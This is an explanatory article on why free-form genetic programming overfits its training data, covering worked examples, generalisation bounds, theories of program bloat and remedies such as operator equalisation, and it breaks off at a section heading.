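# Why free-form genetic programming overfits its training data, and what has been tried against it

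## What is free-form genetic programming, and what counts as overfitting in it?

Genetic programming (GP) is a search method that improves a population of computer programs or formulas by a process modelled on natural selection. The computer generates random candidates, scores each on a task, makes new candidates from the better ones, and repeats the process from the scoring step. The user supplies the building blocks and a measure of success, but does not have to specify the form of the solution. The field grew quickly after John Koza published a book on the method in 1992, and engineers have since used it to evolve electronic circuits, controllers and trading rules. Data analysts often encounter it in symbolic regression, the task of finding both the structure and the constants of a formula that fits numerical data.

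Formulas found this way can fit their training data almost perfectly but predict new data badly, which is called overfitting. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression*, still list overfitting as a challenge that limits the wider use of GP for building features, which are new input variables computed from the raw ones.

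Žegklitz and Pošík (2015), in *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, use "free-form" for models that differ widely in structure and complexity within a single search. This freedom makes GP unusual among fitting methods. When someone fits a straight line, they choose the form beforehand, and the data determine only the slope and intercept. In GP, the data also determine the formula's length and whether it is a line, a cosine, or a quotient of two polynomials.

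### One run, from random trees to a final formula

*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) works through a run small enough to follow by hand. The goal is to recover the formula x² + x + 1 from its values at 21 points, spaced 0.1 apart from −1.0 to 1.0.

GP usually stores a formula as an expression tree, with functions at the inner nodes and variables or constants at the leaves. In the tree for 1 + x·x, the top node is a plus sign with two branches. One branch leads to the leaf 1, and the other leads to a multiplication sign with two leaves, both x. The size of a tree is its number of nodes, here five. Its depth is the number of steps from the top to the farthest leaf, here two.

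Before the run starts, the user chooses the ingredients, in this case addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, the variable x, and random constants between −5 and 5. Division is "protected", meaning it returns 1 whenever the divisor is zero, so that no tree can crash the program. The program then builds trees by drawing ingredients at random until every branch ends in a leaf. Users commonly vary the depth limit between two and six, and make half the trees full, with all leaves at the same depth, while letting the leaves in the other half sit at different depths.

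The example starts with a population of four trees, although Poli and colleagues normally advise at least 500. The trees simplify to x + 1, x² + 1, 2, and x. Most are longer than necessary; for instance, x + 1 appears as (x + 1) − 0.

Each tree gets a fitness score, which is used to choose the candidates that reproduce. Here it is the sum of the absolute errors at the 21 points, so lower is better. The formula x + 1 scores 7.7, x² + 1 scores 11.0, the constant 2 scores 17.98, and x scores 28.7. Nothing else about a formula affects its score, including its size and its behaviour between the points.

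The program then chooses parents, usually by tournament selection, in which it draws a few trees at random and makes the best of them a parent. (The worked example instead draws parents at random, weighted by fitness.) Only the order of the scores matters in a tournament, so a tree that is slightly ahead wins as surely as one that is far ahead. Poli and colleagues point out that this amplifies small differences in fitness. It does so even when those differences come from measurement error.

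Subtree crossover picks a random node in each of two parents and replaces the branch starting at one node with a copy of the branch starting at the other. Suppose the parents are 1 + x·x and (x + 1) − 0, with five nodes each, and the nodes picked are a leaf x in the first and the plus sign in the second. Replacing the leaf with x + 1 gives 1 + (x + 1)·x, which has seven nodes, equals x² + x + 1, and has zero error. Many GP systems keep only this child. *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming* (2003), a page from Koza's company Genetic Programming Inc., follows the same run with a crossover that keeps both children. The second child, made by putting the leaf x in place of x + 1, is x − 0, which has three nodes. Crossover can thus change the size of programs even though it has no rule for making them longer or shorter. Sizes tend to increase over many generations, and researchers call this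 bloat when there is no matching gain in fitness.

Mutation replaces a randomly chosen branch with a new random one. In the example, this changes the 2 in the tree 2 + 0 to x divided by x, which is always 1, and the error drops from 17.98 to 11.0. Reproduction copies a tree unchanged into the next generation. Traditionally, crossover makes about 90% of the new trees and mutation about 1%, though an even mixture of the two also seems to work well.

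In the original scheme, a constant gets a random value when its tree is created and keeps it for the rest of the run. GP can reach other numbers only by combining the ones it has or by mutation, which is a slow way to tune a formula. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (Nomura, Hamano and Ono, 2026) describes the now common practice of refining the constants inside each tree with a numerical routine such as nonlinear least squares. The paper accordingly splits symbolic regression into structure selection, which chooses the shape of the tree and the functions and variables in it, and constant fitting, which adjusts the numbers once the shape is settled.

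The run stops when a tree is good enough or after a set number of generations, typically ten to fifty, and returns the best tree found. In standard GP, training error both guides the search and picks this final tree. Standard GP is the baseline for nearly every proposed remedy. The example run produces a perfect formula after one generation, which Poli and colleagues call contrived. The example is also contrived because its 21 target values are exact.

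### Training, validation and test data

Measured values almost always contain noise, the part of a measurement that does not come from the relation under study and would differ on another occasion. Žegklitz and Pošík describe overfitting as fitting a model to such small deviations in the data instead of to the general trend. Checking for overfitting requires a comparison between models. A model overfits when it follows chance features of its training data so closely that a less closely fitted model would predict new data better.

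The standard way to get new data is to divide the available data into three parts. The search computes fitness on the training set. The validation set is used to choose between finished candidates, and the test set is used only at the end, to estimate the error of the chosen model. The third part is needed whenever models are compared. If an analyst compares several models on the test set and keeps the best, then, as Žegklitz and Pošík explain, information about the test set has leaked into the learning, and the chosen model's test error comes out too low. A GP run produces thousands of candidates, which makes it tempting to choose among them this way.

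The meanings of "validation" and "test" vary somewhat across the literature. Poli and colleagues warn against using performance on "data reserved for validation" to choose which answer to present to a customer. Most authors would call that data the test set.

The generalisation gap puts a number on the difference between old and new data. In the notation of Nomura and colleagues, a formula f has a training error, which is its average loss over the m training points:

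L̂(f) = (1/m) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The program f also has an expected error L(f), its average loss over everything the data source could produce. The gap is L(f) − L̂(f). Computing L(f) exactly requires knowing the source, so a test set is needed to estimate it.

A model can have a small gap between training and test error because it has learned very little. Žegklitz and Pošík ran standard GP 96 times on Two Spirals, an artificial problem that requires telling apart the points of two intertwined spirals. The median error was 0.321 on the training points and 0.326 on the test points, so the classifier was poor on both.

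### Eleven points and two formulas

A made-up data set shows the mechanism. Suppose the true relation is y = x, measured at eleven points, x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with noise that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1. The measured values are then 0.1, 0.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, ending in 1.1.

The correct formula, x, is a tree with one node. It misses every point by exactly 0.1, so its mean squared error on the training data is 0.01. The formula x + 0.1 cos(10πx) has eight nodes: a plus sign, x, a multiplication sign, 0.1, the cosine, another multiplication sign, the constant 10π and x again. Its cosine alternates between 1 and −1 at the eleven measured points, matching the pattern of the noise, so its training error is zero.

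Suppose both formulas predict new points spread evenly between 0 and 1, with fresh noise of the same variance, 0.01. The formula x has an expected squared error of 0.010, all from noise that no formula could predict. The longer formula has the same error from noise, plus error from its wobble. The square of a cosine averages ½ over full cycles, so the wobble adds 0.1² × ½ = 0.005, for a total of 0.015. A version with half the wobble has an expected squared error between these two values.

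| Formula | Nodes | Training error | Expected error on new points | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| x + 0.05 cos(10πx) | 8 | 0.0025 | 0.01125 | 0.00875 |
| x + 0.1 cos(10πx) | 8 | 0 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 |

Down the table, training error falls while error on new points rises, so the worse predictor always wins a tournament between any two of these formulas. Even a wobble of 0.01, a tenth of the full one, beats x by lowering the training error from 0.0100 to 0.0081. The search can therefore reach the bad formula gradually. Once a tree contains a cosine of the right frequency, every adjustment of its constant towards 0.1 improves its fitness.

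The noise in this example alternates so that one short formula can copy it. Real noise is seldom so regular, and a formula needs more nodes or more constants to fit it as closely. The example is also mild, because the wobbly formula still follows the trend. Ten new points may not be enough to tell it from the true formula. If the noise in those points is normally distributed, the wobbly formula still fits them better than the true one about one time in seven.

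Overfitting can happen even when the data contain no noise. If Poli, Langdon and McPhee had allowed sines in their run, it could have produced the formula x² + x + 1 + 5 sin(10πx). Because sin(10πx) is zero at every multiple of 0.1, this formula passes through all 21 exact points, but it is wrong by up to 5 between them.

### Why early results hid the problem

In the early years of GP, researchers commonly reported results on the same data they had used to evolve their programs. Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues (2006), in *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, thought this was excusable in early work because the problems were toys meant to illustrate the method. But they called the practice flawed and complained that the evolutionary computing community still lagged behind the rest of machine learning in avoiding it.

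Reporting only the error on the training data kept overfitting hidden. On a toy problem with exact data and a known formula, zero error usually does mean success. On noisy data, the same reporting makes the wobbly formula in the table look perfect and the true one mediocre, and with a single data set there is no second error to compare. As late as 2008, the *Field Guide* advised using all the training data for fitness when data are scarce, on the grounds that one can avoid overfitting by other means and does not necessarily need holdout data, though near its end it mentions the "ever present danger of over-fitting".

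Gagné and colleagues evolved classifiers for six public data sets, using 1,000 trees over 100 generations, and held out a tenth of the records in each run as a test set. They repeated this until every record had been used for testing, for a total of 100 runs per data set. On radar signals from the ionosphere (351 records), standard GP misclassified 4.1% of the training records and 10.5% of the test records. On spam e-mail (4,601 records), the error rates were 12.8% and 13.6%. An early GP paper would have reported only the training error. The gap is smaller on the larger data set, as one would expect, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

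The constants in their trees were copies of randomly chosen training records, which probably made memorising easier than it is in ordinary symbolic regression. The gap on the ionosphere data is large, but it does not settle whether those classifiers overfitted in the comparative sense, which depends on whether a looser fit would have done better. Gagné and colleagues also evolved classifiers with a training error of 5.9% on the same problem. These got 11.3% of the test records wrong, which is no improvement, although they had learned from only two thirds as much data.

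## Why does searching over structures overfit more easily than fitting parameters?

Fitting a straight line to the eleven points in the example cannot produce x + 0.1 cos(10πx), the formula that copied the noise. GP can produce it because its search includes formulas of every shape. But a fixed form with enough parameters can overfit much worse than the cosine did.

Žegklitz and Pošík note that fixing the structure limits the models an ordinary fitting method can produce, but lets the analyst search classes of different complexity one at a time. A GP run searches many such classes at once, even when its settings stay fixed. They also note that ordinary methods are often deterministic and quickly settle on a local optimum, whereas GP is a slow random search that may not reach even a local optimum precisely. GP's advantage, they write, is that it can easily compute fitness on one data set and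 pick the final model on another, which ordinary methods usually do not allow.

### Polynomials, where only the parameters vary

In polynomial regression, the simplest case for comparison, the analyst fixes the degree d and least squares finds the coefficients of y = w₀ + w₁x + … + w_d xᵈ. Desmond (2025) points out in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* that a polynomial of degree N − 1 can pass exactly through any N points. So fitting parameters alone can also bring the training error to zero on pure noise.

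A polynomial of degree ten does this on the eleven points of the example, but at x = 0.03, where the true value is 0.03, it gives about −2.9. The cosine formula is never more than 0.1 from the true line.

One of the two standard defences against this is to fit polynomials of every degree from 0 to 10 and compare the eleven results on validation data. Each fit is the exact optimum for its degree, and each degree includes all the lower ones, so training error never rises as the degree increases. Validation error usually falls and then rises, and the analyst picks a degree near the minimum. In the example, one or two validation points near either end of the data range would rule out degree ten. The cosine formula is harder to rule out because it stays so close to the trend.

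The other defence is a weight penalty. Instead of the squared error alone, the analyst minimises

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ · Σ wⱼ²

The degree-ten polynomial needs very large coefficients of opposite sign to swing between the points, so even a small λ reduces the swings. Raising this single number moves the fit smoothly from exact interpolation to an almost flat curve.

A weight penalty does not carry over to expression trees. Some trees have no constants to shrink, such as x + x + x + x, which multiplies x by four. Where there are constants, their size is a poor guide to how wildly the formula behaves. Desmond gives the example of θx and x/θ, which describe the same set of straight lines through the origin. For a slope of 10, θ is 10 in the first form and 0.1 in the second, so a squared penalty is 100 for one and 0.01 for the other. Shrinking a constant toward zero also need not simplify the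 formula. In x/θ, it makes the output grow without bound.

Counting the constants is no better. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), the usual way to do this, add a penalty for each fitted constant to a measure of misfit. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, object that two formulas with equally many constants get the same penalty whatever functions they contain. With the eleven points, if the analyst knows that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the cosine formula lowers the misfit term by 11 compared with the formula x. Its two constants add only 4 to the AIC and 4.8 to the BIC, so both criteria prefer the formula that fitted the noise.

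Bartlett and colleagues instead use description length, the amount of information needed to transmit the data with the help of the formula. The structure alone contributes k · log(n) nats, where k is the number of nodes and n the number of distinct symbols. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The cosine formula's structure adds 8 × log 5, or 12.9 nats, but its better fit saves only 5.5. The formula x has one node and one symbol, so its structure adds nothing, and it has the shorter description length.

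Billa, Guidetti and Mandreoli (2026), in *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression*, add a more technical reason to distrust the count. The standard derivations assume that the data determine each constant separately. Evolved formulas often violate this assumption, for instance when two constants appear only as a sum.

In principle, GP has a counterpart to the sweep over degrees. An analyst can limit trees to 5 nodes, then 10, then 20, and compare the results on validation data. Žegklitz and Pošík describe this as one of two ways of using GP, and note that it takes many runs over many combinations of settings and gives unstable results even on the same data. The other way is to let one run search freely over many complexities. They warn that the resulting models are likely to overfit, so other measures are needed to limit overfitting.

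There are also many structures of each size, but only one for each polynomial degree. Bartlett and colleagues listed every formula of one variable with up to ten nodes that they could build from five binary operations, the reciprocal, the variable and free constants. They found 5.2 million valid trees, which reduce to 134,234 different functions. A computer can still fit all of these. Desmond estimates that this takes about 200 processor-hours, and says the number of formulas grows so fast with size that much more computing power would extend the search by barely one node.

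Beyond that size, some kind of search is needed to choose which structures to try. Desmond explains that gradient descent cannot do this because there is no continuous path from one operator to another. A search method has to propose whole candidates and compare their scores.

### The luckiest of 100,000 programs

Picking the best of many scores on the same data produces a bias of its own, because the best score is partly luck. Žegklitz and Pošík ran 500 programs over 200 generations, a fairly ordinary setup that amounts to 100,000 evaluations. Suppose the task is to sort 100 cases into two equally common classes and every program guesses at random. A single program gets 50 cases right on average, and its chance of getting 71 or more is about one in 62,000. The best of 100,000 independent guessers typically gets 71 or 72. That program has a training accuracy of over 70% but would still average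 50% on new cases.

None of these programs adjusted anything to the data, so selection alone produced the gap. With eleven guessers, the same as the number of polynomial degrees in the sweep, the best would get about 58 out of 100 right. More data shrinks the effect. With 1,000 cases, the best of 100,000 guessers gets only about 57% right.

These figures follow a general rule, which Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) state in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. If someone chooses k models without looking at the n data points, the measured and true error rates differ by at most on the order of √(log(k)/n). The number of models enters only through its logarithm, so going from eleven guessers to 100,000 raises the luck only from about 8 cases above chance to about 22.

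GP, though, breeds each generation from the winners of the one before, scored on the same training points. Mania and colleagues note that under such adaptive choice the error can reach the order of √(k/n) rather than √(log k/n). For example, if 101 models guess at random on 100 yes-or-no cases, and we reverse all the guesses of any that got fewer than half right, each then gets about 54 right. A majority vote among them gets about 79 right, although it is still no better than chance on new cases. By using the scores, about a hundred guessers beat the best of 100,000 independent ones on the original cases. Crossover does not take votes, but it does assemble new trees from parts of trees that have already scored well on the same data.

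Overfitting is reduced by the fact that programs in a GP run are related, since related programs tend to be right and wrong on the same cases. If two programs agree on 95 cases out of 100, one cannot be very lucky while the other is unlucky, so the pair has hardly more chances of a lucky score than a single program. Mania and colleagues prove that such similarity tightens the guarantee against overfitting, and they measured it on 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. If similarity is ignored, the 50,000 test images are enough to measure 257,397 models to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Taking similarity into account allows about four times as many.

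The measurements concern neural networks, and nobody seems to have made the same calculation for a GP population. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024) did measure how often GP repeats itself. In *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, they simplified every formula that GP visited to a standard form and found that only 10 to 20% were distinct. In their runs with the shortest trees, about half the formulas reduced to a constant.

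Repetition of this kind helps only a little. If only 10,000 of the 100,000 guessers are distinct, the best still gets about 69 cases right instead of 71 or 72, because the best score depends on the logarithm of the number of distinct guessers. Similarity among the distinct programs probably matters more. Kronberger and colleagues limited their formulas to 20 nodes and one input variable, and they do not know whether repeats are as common in ordinary runs.

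### Finite limits on what programs can memorise

Unlike the guessers, real programs can be written to fit the training data. Amil, Bredeche and colleagues (2009), in *A Statistical Learning Perspective of Genetic Programming*, give the extreme case. Every case has the label 1, and the input x is a random number between 0 and 1. One possible program stores all the training inputs, answers 1 if its input equals one of them, and otherwise answers 0. Its training error is zero, however many cases there are. On a new input it is wrong with probability 1, because a new random number practically never repeats an old one.

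This program needs a comparison for every training case, so it has to grow with the data, and a limit on size rules it out. Amil and colleagues formalised this using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. A straight line in the plane can separate three points in all eight ways but cannot do so for any four, so its VC dimension is three. A class with a finite VC dimension cannot memorise arbitrarily large data sets, and with enough data its training error becomes a reliable guide to its error on new data.

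The VC dimension is provably finite for programs with bounded length, running time and numbers of constants, variables and exponentials. Without exponentials, the upper limit grows in proportion to the number of constants and the length of the computation. With exponentials, it also contains the square of the number of constants times the number of exponentials. There is no such result for unbounded programs. *PhysicsGP*, a paper on using GP to select events in physics data, calls it meaningless to compute a VC dimension for GP in general, because VC dimension is a property of a fully specified class of models, and unbounded programs can contain polynomials of any size.

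Amil and colleagues used this to derive a remedy. It arranges the programs in nested levels of increasing complexity and minimises the training error plus a penalty √((32/n) · V · log(e·n)), where n is the number of cases and V is the VC limit of the level that contains the program. As n grows, the error on new data converges to the lowest that any classifier could achieve. Minimising training error alone does not guarantee this, as the program with the stored inputs shows.

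The guarantee is of little use for data sets of ordinary size. For V = 10 and 1,000 cases, the penalty is about 1.6, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 takes around 450,000 cases. The guarantee also covers only two-class problems, while most of this literature is about predicting numbers. Later researchers have included estimates of such complexity measures in the fitness function, with much smaller weights.

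### A bound with separate terms for structure and constants

Nomura and colleagues published a bound in 2026 for the trees and the regression problems that GP users actually work with. The bound covers all trees with at most s nodes and depth at most D, and it requires three things:

- The loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction does.
- No permitted tree ever outputs a value beyond ±B.
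- The constants of a tree, taken as a list of numbers, have length at most R, and moving them by a small distance changes the output by at most G times that distance.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training points, every permitted formula f satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + C₁·R·G·√(s/m) + C₂·B·√(log|T|/m) + C₃·√(log(1/δ)/m)

Here L is the expected error, L̂ the training error and |T| the number of permitted tree structures. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are unspecified fixed numbers. The term with R·G accounts for fitting constants, the term with log|T| for choosing a structure, and the last term for the chance that the training sample was unusual.

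The proof starts from Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely, on average, the best formula in the class can match random +1 or −1 labels assigned to the training inputs. A class that matches random labels well can also fit noise. By a standard theorem, the generalisation gap is at most a fixed multiple of this complexity, plus the term for unusual samples.

The next step is to account for the choice of structure. For a fixed tree, flipping one sign changes the best match achievable by varying the constants by at most 2B/m, so this best match usually stays within about B/√m of its average. The whole class is the union of |T| such families, and the best of |T| quantities that each vary by B/√m exceeds the average by at most B·√(2 log|T|/m). This is the same calculation as for the 100,000 guessers, with structures in place of programs.

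The proof handles the constants by covering their possible settings with a grid. Two settings closer together than ε/G give outputs closer together than ε, so a tree with p constants needs at most (1 + 2RG/ε)ᵖ grid points. The logarithm of this number is proportional to p. Summing over all values of ε gives a term proportional to R·G·√(p/m), and s can replace p because a tree cannot have more constants than nodes.

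The last step is to count the structures. The number of tree shapes with s nodes and depth at most D grows roughly as ρ^s, where ρ = 4·cos²(π/(D + 2)). Every inner node carries one of the available functions, and every leaf carries a variable, a fixed number or a constant to fit. To simplify the count, the proof allows both kinds of label at every node, which can only overestimate the number of trees.

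With three functions of one argument, four of two arguments, five fixed terminals and a depth limit of 8, ρ is 3.62. There are seven functions, and a leaf can be any of the five terminals or the constant to fit, which makes six possible labels. Each node therefore multiplies the number of trees by about 3.62 × 7 × 6 = 152, which adds 5.0 nats to log|T|. The table shows √(log|T|/m) for 1,000 training points, leaving out C₂ and B.

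| Models the search may choose from | log of the number of structures | Structure term at m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One polynomial of fixed degree | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomials of degree 0 to 10 | 2.4 | 0.05 |
| Trees of up to 20 nodes | 100 | 0.32 |
| Trees of up to 100 nodes | 502 | 0.71 |

With a single fixed structure, |T| is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the structure term vanishes. Fitting parameters therefore leaves only the term for the constants in the bound, to which searching over trees adds the structure term. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, a bound with a structure term of 0.71 guarantees almost nothing. Getting that term down to 0.1 takes about 10,000 training points for trees of 20 nodes and 50,000 for trees of 100. The depth limit makes little difference, since removing it would add only 0.1 nats per node to the logarithm of |T|.

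The penalty for constants depends on G, the sensitivity of the output to the constants. Nomura and colleagues give exp(exp(cx)) as an example of a formula with a high G. At x = 2, raising c from 1 to 1.01 increases the output by 16%, from about 1,618 to about 1,879. In their contrasting example, sin(c₂x) + c₃x, raising both constants from 1 to 1.01 changes the output at x = 2 by 0.4%. A tree with one constant can therefore be more flexible than a tree with several, which is another reason why counting constants is misleading. Interval arithmetic, which computes the range of values a formula can take, helps to exclude trees whose output is this sensitive.

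In practice, overfitting from the search over structures is not independent of overfitting from fitting constants. Modern systems fit the constants of every candidate before comparing candidates, so a wrong structure can score best because its constants happened to fit this particular sample well. Billa and colleagues tested this by splitting the data into parts with different input distributions, fitting each candidate's constants separately on every part, and scoring the candidate with the averaged constants.

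When data are plentiful and determine a correct formula's constants uniquely, every part of the data gives the same constants, so averaging them does not worsen the fit. A wrong formula tends to need different constants on different parts, and the averages then fit badly. On synthetic problems and ten real data sets, this method recovered the right formulas more often and gave a better balance of accuracy and size than ordinary fitting. How much a candidate's score worsened was also associated with its generalisation gap. Repeating the ordinary fit did not have the same effect.

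### How much weight the bound can bear

Nomura and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is a worst case and does not depend on the data. It must hold even for the formula whose training error is most misleading, and it gives every formula in the class the same margin. For trees of up to eight nodes, x and x + 0.1 cos(10πx) have the same margin, so the bound still ranks the cosine formula first because its training error is lower. The bound favours small trees only when someone compares classes with different size limits, as Amil and colleagues did with their nested levels. A single G also has to cover all permitted trees, so allowing exp(exp(cx)) into the class raises the margin for straight lines too.

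The count of structures is also too high, because a node is either an inner node or a leaf and so never has 42 possible labels. Counting each node only once gives about 2.5 nats per node instead of 5.0, even with no depth limit. This lowers the structure term from 0.32 to 0.23 for trees of 20 nodes and from 0.71 to 0.51 for trees of 100.

Many of the remaining trees compute the same function as another tree. Kronberger and colleagues found 80,407 different expressions of up to 10 nodes for their function set, and 1,083,803 of up to 12. The logarithm of the count therefore grows by about 1.3 nats per node, compared with about 3.8 in the formula of Nomura and colleagues. These counts cover only short formulas of one variable, but they suggest that the true penalty for choosing a structure is perhaps half to two thirds of the one in the bound.

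Measured gaps between training and test error are smaller still. On the ionosphere data, standard GP trained on about 316 records, and its error rate was 6.4 percentage points higher on the test records than on the training records. For that many records and the functions in the table, the structure term is 0.56 for trees of only 20 nodes, about nine times the measured gap. The comparison is rough because those classifiers used other functions and a different loss, but these differences probably don't account for a factor of nine.

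*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression* (2024) points out that very large neural networks should generalise badly according to their VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, yet often generalise very well. So a large bound on generalisation error is weak evidence that a particular model overfits. The bound can still show the direction of an effect, since the guarantee gets weaker with more structures to choose from or more sensitive constants, and stronger with more data.

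Kocabay, Akkuş and Yalçın (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery*, argue that the bound should depend on the depth of the tree and how much each function can amplify a change in its input, rather than on the number of structures. In their main result, the generalization gap scales as Lᵈ/√n, where L is the largest amplification, d the depth and n the number of data points.

The full version of their bound is less encouraging because it contains the factor (K·b·√2·L)ᵈ⁻¹, where K is the number of functions and b the largest number of arguments. For seven functions of up to two arguments, no amplification (L = 1) and depth 8, this factor is about 1.2 billion. The headline result omits these powers of K and b because it treats both as fixed. For typical searches, this bound is far looser than the one that counts trees. In their experiments, the gap tended to grow with the estimated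 Lᵈ/√n, but they fitted the constants of trees with a given depth and did not search over structures. The result is therefore better evidence about sensitivity, which Nomura and colleagues also include, than about how much choosing a structure adds to overfitting.

Another doubt is that the bounds describe the best fit in the whole class, and GP may come nowhere near it. Kronberger and colleagues could check this because they had listed every expression of up to 12 nodes. They ran a simple GP system 50 times on each of two physics data sets, one on flow in rough pipes and one on accelerations in galaxies, and no run found the best expression. On the pipe data, the smallest possible mean squared error with 12 nodes was 0.00146, while the best run reached 0.00201 and the average run 0.00539. Operon, a much more advanced system, came closer but also missed the optimum. To reach the same quality,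 GP had to visit about ten times as many expressions as an idealised random search that never visited the same expression twice.

A search this weak can protect against overfitting by accident, because it may never find the formula that fits the noise. But it misses good formulas for the same reason, and the resulting model fits both training data and new data poorly, like the classifiers for the two spirals. This protection is also unreliable, because the search's weakness depends on the size limit. When Kronberger and colleagues raised the limit on the pipe data from 12 to 20 nodes, and the population from 100 to 500, the simple system's average training error dropped to 0.00133, below the lowest error any 12-node expression could reach.

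## Is growth in program size the cause of overfitting?

Programs in a GP run often bloat, which means they keep getting longer well after their fit has nearly stopped improving. Early theory predicted that length would eventually grow with the square of the number of generations. Langdon tested this in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, running two simple benchmarks for up to 600 generations. Length eventually grew quadratically on the continuous problem, but on the discrete one the population converged, which limited growth.

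Bloat makes runs slow and formulas hard to read. Many GP users believe it also causes overfitting. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026), a paper on using a language model to speed up the search for new features, still describes overfitting as a consequence of bloat.

### Why programs grow

Kronberger's *Symbolic Regression for Knowledge Discovery* (2010) divides surplus code into two kinds. Inviable code never runs, for example because no input reaches its branch of a conditional. Unoptimised code runs, but it harms the fit, adds too little to justify its length, or could be shorter, as with x + x + x + x instead of 4x. Some researchers think symbolic regression suffers mainly from unoptimised code, though Kronberger treats the question as open.

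The oldest theory of bloat is that inactive code protects programs from crossover. If 90 of a program's 100 nodes have no effect on its output, a random crossover point falls among them nine times out of ten, and the child keeps its parent's fitness. Selection then favours programs with a lot of inactive code. *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, an early experimental study of program growth, found this explanation incomplete, and by 2010 Kronberger no longer considered it valid for tree-based GP.

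Removal bias is a related explanation for program growth. Inactive branches are usually small and low in the tree, so a crossover inside one, which leaves fitness unchanged, can remove only a few nodes. The branch that comes in from the other parent can be any size. Children that keep their parent's fitness therefore tend to be larger than the parent.

A third theory attributes growth to the fact that any function has many more long versions than short ones (x, x + 0, x + 0 + 0 and so on), and it doesn't depend on inactive code or crossover. Once improvements become rare, selection mostly chooses among programs of equal fitness, and most of those are long. The same growth should occur in any search over programs of variable length that scores them on fitness alone. The theory also implies that growth stops when fitness is constant or random, and experiments have confirmed this.

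Crossover bias, the most recent of the four, attributes growth to the spread of sizes that crossover produces. The two five-node parents from the worked example, 1 + x·x and (x + 1) − 0, have 25 equally likely pairs of crossover points. Eleven pairs give a child with five nodes, four give three nodes, four give seven, three give nine, and three give a single leaf. The average is still five. But a tree must have at least one node and has no upper limit, so repeated crossover produces very many tiny trees and a few huge ones. Tiny trees score badly on most problems, so selection removes them and the average size goes up. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) traces this account to a mathematical model that Dignum and Poli developed and checked empirically.

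There is also newer evidence that programs can grow without operators that favour long ones. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) studies linear GP, in which a program is a list of instructions instead of a tree. In its experiments, the genetic operators added and removed instructions equally often, but the programs still grew throughout the run.

### The argument from description length

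None of these theories involves noise or new data. The usual link between bloat and overfitting comes from the minimum description length principle, the idea behind the score on which x did better than the cosine formula. In *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012) explain that a complex solution is more likely than a simple one to contain information specific to the training data.

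Counting the nodes in an evolved tree can greatly overestimate the information in the function it computes. The tree x + 0·(x + x·x) has nine nodes and gives exactly the same predictions as x. In the earlier example with eleven noisy points, it would therefore predict new data better than the smaller, eight-node cosine formula that copied the noise. Simplifying both trees before counting their nodes would avoid ranking them wrongly by size, but GP systems usually compare trees without simplifying them.

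Surplus code can sometimes hurt generalisation. Unoptimised code includes pieces that improve the training fit only slightly for their length, and they may do so by fitting noise. Inviable code can also do harm. If a tree returns x except when x exceeds 1.2, and no training input does, the other branch never runs during evolution. Selection therefore can't act on what that branch returns, and it could return anything for an input above 1.2.

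### Operator equalisation, or GP without bloat

If bloat causes overfitting, a GP system that does not bloat should overfit less. Operator equalisation, which Dignum and Poli designed on the basis of crossover bias, made this testable. It controls how many programs of each length enter the next generation.

Kronberger describes the procedure. The system sorts programs into bins by length:

bin = ⌊(length − 1) / width⌋ + 1

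The brackets mean rounding down. With a bin width of 10, programs of 1 to 10 nodes go into bin 1 and programs of 11 to 20 nodes into bin 2. Selection and crossover produce a child as usual, but each bin has a fixed capacity, and the child joins the next generation only if its bin has room. Otherwise the system discards it. This repeats until the population is full.

In the original version the user sets the capacities. Since few users know which lengths a problem needs, a later version recalculates them in every generation:

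capacity of bin i = round(N · fᵢ / Σ fⱼ)

Each bin holds programs of similar length, and its capacity is proportional to their average fitness, on a scale where higher is better. With a population of 1,000 programs and three bins whose average fitness is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the capacities are 200, 500 and 300. A child can enter a full bin if it is fitter than every program already there. A child too long for any existing bin can enter only if it is the best program of the run so far, in which case the system creates a new bin for it.

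Both exceptions depend on training fitness, so a longer program that fits the noise better than any program before it can still enter the population. Operator equalisation stops growth that doesn't reduce training error, but a program that overfits does reduce it.

Kronberger compared this version with GP under fixed size limits on two artificial data sets and one from a chemical plant, averaging the results of 30 runs, each with 2,000 programs and 50 generations. With equalisation, bloat rose quickly at first and then stayed level. The best programs fitted the training data slightly worse than those evolved under fixed size limits.

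Silva later found that equalisation produces a nearly flat distribution of program sizes, with about as many small programs as large ones, as Trujillo, Muñoz and colleagues (2016) report in *neat Genetic Programming*. This conflicts with the theory behind the method, which treats small programs as harmful and so implies that equalisation works by keeping them out. They also point out that generating and rejecting so many children takes a lot of computing time, which the method was partly meant to save. But equalisation does control bloat, which is all that is needed to test whether bloat causes overfitting.

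### Two drug problems

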